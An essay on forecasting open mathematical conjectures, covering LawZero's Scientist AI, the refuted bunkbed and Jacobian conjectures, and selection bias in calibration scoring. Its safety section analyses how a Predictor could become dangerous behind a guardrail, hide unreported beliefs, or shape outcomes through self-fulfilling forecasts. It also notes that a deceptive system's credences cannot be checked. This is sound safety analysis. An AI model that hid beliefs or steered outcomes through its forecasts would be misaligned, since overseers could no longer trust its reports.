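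According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor's training dataset includes proven mathematical results, the outputs of executed code and direct measurements as facts, and everything else as a record of who said what. If a complexity theorist writes that NP ≠ coNP, the dataset contains only the fact that she wrote it. During training, the Predictor must also give a probability to "NP ≠ coNP" itself, as one possible explanation of why she wrote it. Another is that her colleagues all say so. A claim therefore doesn't become a fact just because a thousand people repeat it, which should help with conjectures that everybody believes for the same weak reason.

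Critics doubt that a system can learn from verified theorems what it means for a statement about psychology or politics to be true. Bengio told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the worst likely outcome in such areas is that the system assigns a probability far from 0 and 1. This doubt applies less to mathematical conjectures, because they are the same kind of statement as the theorems in the dataset.

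A second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements, and Bengio and colleagues give a proof sketch as an example. Suppose the Predictor's immediate estimate for a conjecture is 0.5, and the Explainer proposes a sketch that depends on one lemma. The Predictor assigns a probability of 0.8 to the lemma, 0.95 to the conjecture if the lemma is true, and 0.3 to the conjecture if the lemma is false. The combined credence is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.82, and a reader can see which lemma it depends on.

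The theory's guarantees are weakest for open conjectures, where a forecaster most needs them. If the data settle a statement in principle, its exact posterior is 0 or 1, and a credence of 0.82 reflects only a lack of computing power. Bengio and colleagues argue that with enough computation, the Predictor will rarely be confident when the exact posterior is not, but their paper leaves corrections for limited computation out of scope. Conjectures remain open because nobody has done enough computation or thinking to settle them, so only tests can show whether the Predictor's 0.82 is informative.

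### Why the Predictor is supposed to be safe

A forecaster who can influence the outcome may be tempted to make the forecast come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then plays badly on purpose. To avoid this, LawZero would train the Predictor only on how well it explains a fixed dataset. Developers would not be allowed to reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on what happens after people use its predictions.

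Training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if it would probably cause some specified harm even behind a guardrail, a filter that withholds answers whose estimated risk is too high. They prove that, under their assumptions,

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C · R

When all possible Predictors are grouped by how well they fit the data, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group, assuming the network's weights are picked at random. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion.

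The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions of C and R, so the argument depends on whether both numbers are small. For R, Bengio and colleagues argue that a harmful plan requires many coordinated false answers about risk, which a random network would hardly ever give. But R also covers the Predictors that fit the data very well. A random network is almost never one of these, so it is hard to know what share of them is dangerous. For C, they argue that training contains no signal that favours danger. An accidental link between accuracy and danger could still increase the dangerous share, and the theorem assumes this effect is limited.

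Another objection is that a network may have beliefs it doesn't report. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer's statements have to contribute to accurate predictions, but they admit that beliefs nobody can put into words might stay hidden. Some critics also expect a system that never acts to be worse at science, since experiments are the usual way to separate causes from correlations. Bengio answers that it can learn from records of other people's experiments and estimate which new experiment would be most informative. The objection is even weaker in mathematics, where running a program can often serve as the experiment.

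A harmless Predictor could also give dangerous advice. Someone might ask how to cure cancer and learn that the most promising plan is to build a powerful agent. The guardrail is supposed to catch such cases, but the safety argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse or agents that other people build on top of the Predictor.

So far, Scientist AI is mostly a plan. Bengio and colleagues describe what the data preparation has to achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it. Bengio also says the mathematical guarantees require training a model from scratch, which would cost much more than retraining an existing one.

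### What a credence can decide

A good credence in a conjecture would help people decide whether to look for a proof or a counterexample. Suppose a team has a year to work on a conjecture, and its credence in it is 0.8. If the conjecture is true, the team has a 5 per cent chance of finding a proof in that year. If it is false, the team has a 30 per cent chance of finding a counterexample. Working on a proof then succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.05 = 4 per cent, and looking for a counterexample succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 per cent. The team should therefore look for a counterexample, even though it thinks the conjecture is probably true. Working on a proof would be the better choice only if its credence were above 6/7, or about 0.86.

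The other decision is whether to rely on a safety scheme that works only if the conjecture is true. If relying on the scheme gains 1 when the conjecture is true and loses 99 when it is false, a credence above 0.99 is needed to justify relying on it. Few forecasters could show that they are that precise. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.99 to each of 100 unrelated claims, but such claims are true only 97 per cent of the time. There is still a one in five chance that at most one claim turns out false, which would look like perfect calibration.

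LawZero's safety argument doesn't help here, because it doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes. If the Predictor honestly assigns a probability of 0.995 to a false conjecture and somebody deploys a scheme because of it, the resulting harm doesn't contradict the theorem.

The weakest part of the case for a scheme may be the assumptions behind a conjecture rather than the conjecture itself. Suppose a team assigns a conjecture a 0.95 probability of being true and thinks there is only a 0.3 chance that a real system meets its assumptions. If the two are independent, the probability that both hold is 0.285, and a proof would raise it only to 0.3. If experiments showed that the assumptions were 60 per cent likely to hold, the probability would double to 0.57 without any proof. A team can therefore use its credence in a conjecture to decide whether to stop working on the mathematics for now.

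Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome. If a trusted system gives a 10 per cent chance that anyone will prove a theorem by 2030, researchers may turn to other problems. If it gives 60 per cent, more of them may try. Either forecast may then come true because it was published. In Scientist AI, the Predictor would estimate the effect of each possible announcement, and separate code that people can inspect would choose between the self-fulfilling ones. A credence in the conjecture itself doesn't have this problem, because no announcement can change whether the conjecture is true.

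### A conjecture that looked obvious

Using open conjectures as prediction targets assumes that somebody can forecast unproved mathematics reasonably well, but many confident people have been wrong in recent years. One example is the bunkbed conjecture, which the physicist Pieter Kasteleyn posed in 1985. It is about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. An identical copy of a graph sits above the original, and vertical posts join some of the points to their copies. Each line on both levels is then deleted with the same probability, but the posts stay. Kasteleyn conjectured that a point on the lower level is always at least as likely to stay connected to a second point on that level as to the second point's copy on the upper level.

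This seems obvious, since a path to the upper level also has to go through a post. "Anything our brain tells us suggests the conjecture should be true," the graph theorist Maria Chudnovsky said in Quanta Magazine's *Math's 'Bunkbed Conjecture' Has Been Debunked* (2024). Mathematicians had proved it for several families of graphs and for every graph with at most two posts. In *The bunkbed conjecture is false*, Gladkov, Pak and Zimin (2025) report that they checked every connected graph with up to eight points by computer and found no exception. They then had a neural network propose graphs with 20 and 30 points and estimated the two probabilities from 4,000 random deletions each. The connection on the lower level was always more likely.

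The counterexample grew out of Lawrence Hollom's June 2024 work on a different problem, about hypergraphs, in which one link can join three points at once. He found a case with six such links where the connection to the upper level had probability 13/64 and the one on the lower level 12/64. Gladkov and colleagues replaced each link with a large piece of ordinary graph that behaves in nearly the same way. Each piece is a row of 1,204 points, all joined to one further point, and has 2,407 lines (1,203 along the row and 1,204 to the further point). The six pieces together have 14,442 lines and, because they share some points, 7,222 points.

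No test on small graphs would have suggested this. Gladkov and colleagues think a version with 82 points may be possible, but even in that version the two probabilities would differ by only about 10⁻⁴⁷. Detecting that difference by random sampling would take roughly 10⁹⁴ trials. The tests would have given the same results whether the conjecture was true or false, so they should hardly have changed anyone's confidence in it.

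Igor Pak had doubted the conjecture from the start because it covered every graph and he saw no reason for it to hold so widely. That was a good argument, but Pak doubts old conjectures in general, and someone who always expects a refutation will sometimes be right. To judge him as a forecaster, we would also need to know how many of the conjectures he doubts are true.

### A counterexample short enough for a social media post

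The Jacobian conjecture, posed in 1939, concerns which polynomial maps have polynomial inverses. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has an inverse that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point. If a map has a polynomial inverse, this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. The conjecture was that the reverse also holds.

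On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a map in three dimensions that refutes it. He credited Claude Fable 5, one of the company's models, with work on the problem. The map sends (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), as *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) points out. A reader can check these values by hand. By the next day, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz had verified the map with a proof assistant (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

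The counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture was much harder to find than to check. A general map of the same degree has 360 coefficients, and 1,329 coefficients of its Jacobian determinant have to vanish. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao therefore thought a brute-force search was very unlikely to have found it. But less than two months later, van den Essen, who had worked on the problem since 1985, showed in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) how a person could have found a counterexample with very simple mathematics.

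It is hard to say how confident mathematicians were in the Jacobian conjecture before it was refuted, because hardly anyone had written down a credence. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* quotes a forum user who remarked in 2017 that, for all anyone knew, a smart undergraduate might simply write down a counterexample. A counterexample did later refute the conjecture, though it didn't come from an undergraduate, and the remark gave no probability.

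A question about "the Jacobian conjecture" would also have needed to specify which dimensions it covered. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, extends the construction to every higher dimension, but the two-dimensional case is still open, so a forecast about that case can't be scored yet.

The Gaussian Moments Conjecture implies the Jacobian conjecture, so refuting the Jacobian conjecture refuted both. An explicit counterexample to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture followed almost immediately. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro constructed it after a single prompt, which told it that the Jacobian conjecture was false. A forecaster who had been confident of both conjectures would lose points twice for the same mistake.

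Newer claims can be disproved faster. A paper for a 2026 computer science conference proposed the low-norm Nullstellensatz hypothesis, which is about short cryptographic proofs. Roughly, the hypothesis was that every polynomial of a certain kind can be written as a combination of given simple constraints, using coefficients not much larger than the polynomial's own. By late May, Jin (2026) had proved in *Low-Norm Nullstellensatz Hypothesis for the AND Code is False* that the coefficients sometimes have to be exponentially larger. Jin credits ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with the core idea.

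### Why the settled claims are a biased sample

Together with three cases from complexity theory and alignment theory, these refutations give the following record.

| Claim | Posed | Settled | Outcome | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunkbed conjecture | 1985 | 2024 | false | one large graph and a proof about it |
| Jacobian conjecture, dimension above two | 1939 | 2026 | false | one short map |
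| Gaussian Moments Conjecture | by 2017 | 2026 | false | follows from the Jacobian refutation |
| Low-norm Nullstellensatz hypothesis | 2026 | 2026 | false | a general proof |
| Exponential time hypothesis | around 2000 | 2026, under review | false | a general proof |
| VP ≠ VNP | 1979 | 2026, as reported | true | two independent proofs |
| Natural latents conjecture | 2025 | 2026 | true, with a large constant | a computer-checked proof |

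Five of the seven claims were false, but this doesn't show that most conjectures are false, because I chose several of these cases for being famous surprises. Even a complete list of settled conjectures would be misleading, because true and false claims take different amounts of time to settle.

A typical conjecture says that every object of some kind has a certain property. A single counterexample can refute it, and somebody may find one without understanding much about the other objects. A proof has to cover all the objects, usually infinitely many of them, so there may be no partial success for decades and then a very long proof. There are exceptions. Jin had to prove something about every possible way of writing a polynomial, and refuting P ≠ NP would require an algorithm and a proof that it always works.

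A made-up example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose 80 of 100 open conjectures are true. Each year, mathematicians refute 10 per cent of the false ones still open and prove 2 per cent of the true ones.

| After ten years | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 14.6 | 13.0 | 53% |
| Still open | 65.4 | 7.0 | 90% |

A forecaster who gave every conjecture a probability of 0.8 at the start was perfectly calibrated. But only 53 per cent of the settled conjectures turned out to be true, so scoring the forecaster on those alone gives an average Brier loss of 0.32. Someone who knew nothing and gave every conjecture 0.5 would look better, with a loss of 0.25. Training forecasters on such scores would teach them to be too sceptical.

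In the second row of the table, surviving for ten years should raise a conjecture's credence from 0.8 to 0.9. The size of the increase depends on whether people would have found a counterexample if there was one. For the bunkbed conjecture they wouldn't have, so its 39 years of survival were weak evidence. The increase also depends on how hard people looked, which outsiders seldom know. Gladkov and colleagues note that failed attempts to refute the bunkbed conjecture remain largely unreported.

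Capable AI systems may have made the bias worse for a while. If they speed up the search for counterexamples more than the search for proofs, the first results will include unusually many refutations. People who see those results may come to distrust all conjectures, just when the surviving ones have become more credible.

### What anyone has measured

Very little research seems to have measured how well calibrated people or machines are on open conjectures. The best-known opinion surveys are the polls on P versus NP by the computer scientist William Gasarch. About 100 people answered in 2002, 152 in 2012 and 124 in 2019. The share who expected P ≠ NP rose from 61 to 83 and then to 88 per cent.

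If 88 per cent of respondents vote for P ≠ NP, each of those voters might be nearly certain or only slightly inclined that way, so these numbers are not credences. The respondents also chose to take part and could read each other's arguments, so the growing agreement may partly reflect a shared culture. Above all, nobody can score the polls until the question is resolved, and even then they would provide only one data point.

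Alignment researchers made a few forecasts about the natural latents conjecture that we can compare with what happened, but we can learn almost nothing about calibration from forecasts about a single problem. The prediction market on the constant in Lorell's theorem was closer to a proper test, but traders bet on how far people would get by a certain date, not on what the true constant is.

The published evidence about language models is mostly anecdotal. Shortly after the Jacobian conjecture was refuted, Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude what most mathematicians had believed about it before the refutation. Claude replied that no counterexample existed and that the problem was still open. Its training data predated the discovery, so it was reasonable to doubt that the conjecture had been refuted, but the answer should have allowed for recent news.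 Minimaxir (2026) made the test harder by showing the counterexample to 14 language models from different companies. Each model had to choose between its training, which indicated that the problem was open, and a calculation it could do itself.

Scientist AI is meant to handle this conflict well, since its dataset would keep the report "experts say the problem is open" separate from the result of a calculation. A test with one claim can't measure calibration, whatever the 14 models answered. A model that always agrees with the user would pass the test, but it would also accept a false counterexample.

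A proper test would start from a list of conjectures fixed in advance and chosen by a rule that ignores how likely they are to be settled soon. For each conjecture, forecasters and models would give the probability that it is true and the probability that somebody will settle it by a certain date. The forecasts about settlement can be scored for every conjecture, including those that stay open, but the forecasts about truth can be scored only for settled ones. Scoring the latter would therefore require a correction for the different speeds at which proofs and refutations are found. Conjectures that are already settled would not work for this test, because a language model may have read the answer.

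Easier claims can provide far more data. An automated prover settles thousands of small lemmas a day, and a predictor could assign each a credence before the prover starts. This would show whether the predictor is calibrated on lemmas that take a machine a few minutes. Its credences could still be badly wrong for a problem that people have failed to solve for forty years, just as results for small graphs were little evidence about the bunkbed conjecture.

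### When a machine can attempt the proof

If an AI system can prove or refute a conjecture in an afternoon, there isn't much point in asking another one for a credence. A proof also requires less trust, because people can check it even if a careless or deceptive system wrote it. They can't check a credence of 0.97 in the same way, so they have to trust the system's honesty and calibration.

So far, the clearest AI-produced result on an alignment conjecture is Lorell's proof about natural latents. OpenAI's bound for element distinctness is relevant to the debate conjecture about query counts but doesn't settle it.

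Provers will still fail on many problems, and their failures are informative if people record them. Suppose that in a day a prover usually refutes half of the false claims of a certain kind and proves a fifth of the true ones. If it spends a day on a conjecture with a credence of 0.8 and neither proves nor refutes it, the credence should rise to 0.64/0.74, or about 0.86. A second failed run should raise the credence less, because the same prover is likely to miss the same things.

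Computing time also costs money, and a cheap probability estimate can help decide where to spend it. If a lemma has only a 5 per cent chance of being true, a team that needs it should change its plan before paying for a long proof search.

Forecasters can also help with finished proofs that nobody has checked. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by a model that isn't publicly available. Many come with proofs in Lean, but OpenAI warns that the results without a formal proof could contain errors. If 300 had no formal proof and one in twenty of those were seriously wrong, 15 results would be false, and readers wouldn't know which. Experts could easily spend years finding them. The first proof about natural latents was only one argument, and it looked sound for almost two months.

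This release could provide the missing calibration data for open conjectures. Forecasters and models could give each unchecked manuscript a probability of being correct. Researchers would then pick a hundred at random and formalise or refute each one, however long it takes. The random selection would keep easy refutations from dominating the results. The test would only cover claims that already have a proposed proof, so it would provide little evidence about conjectures without one.

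Provers can't help with questions that nobody has stated exactly, such as the shutdown problem. One can forecast whether researchers will agree on an exact statement, but mathematical talent may not help much with that because it is a forecast about people.
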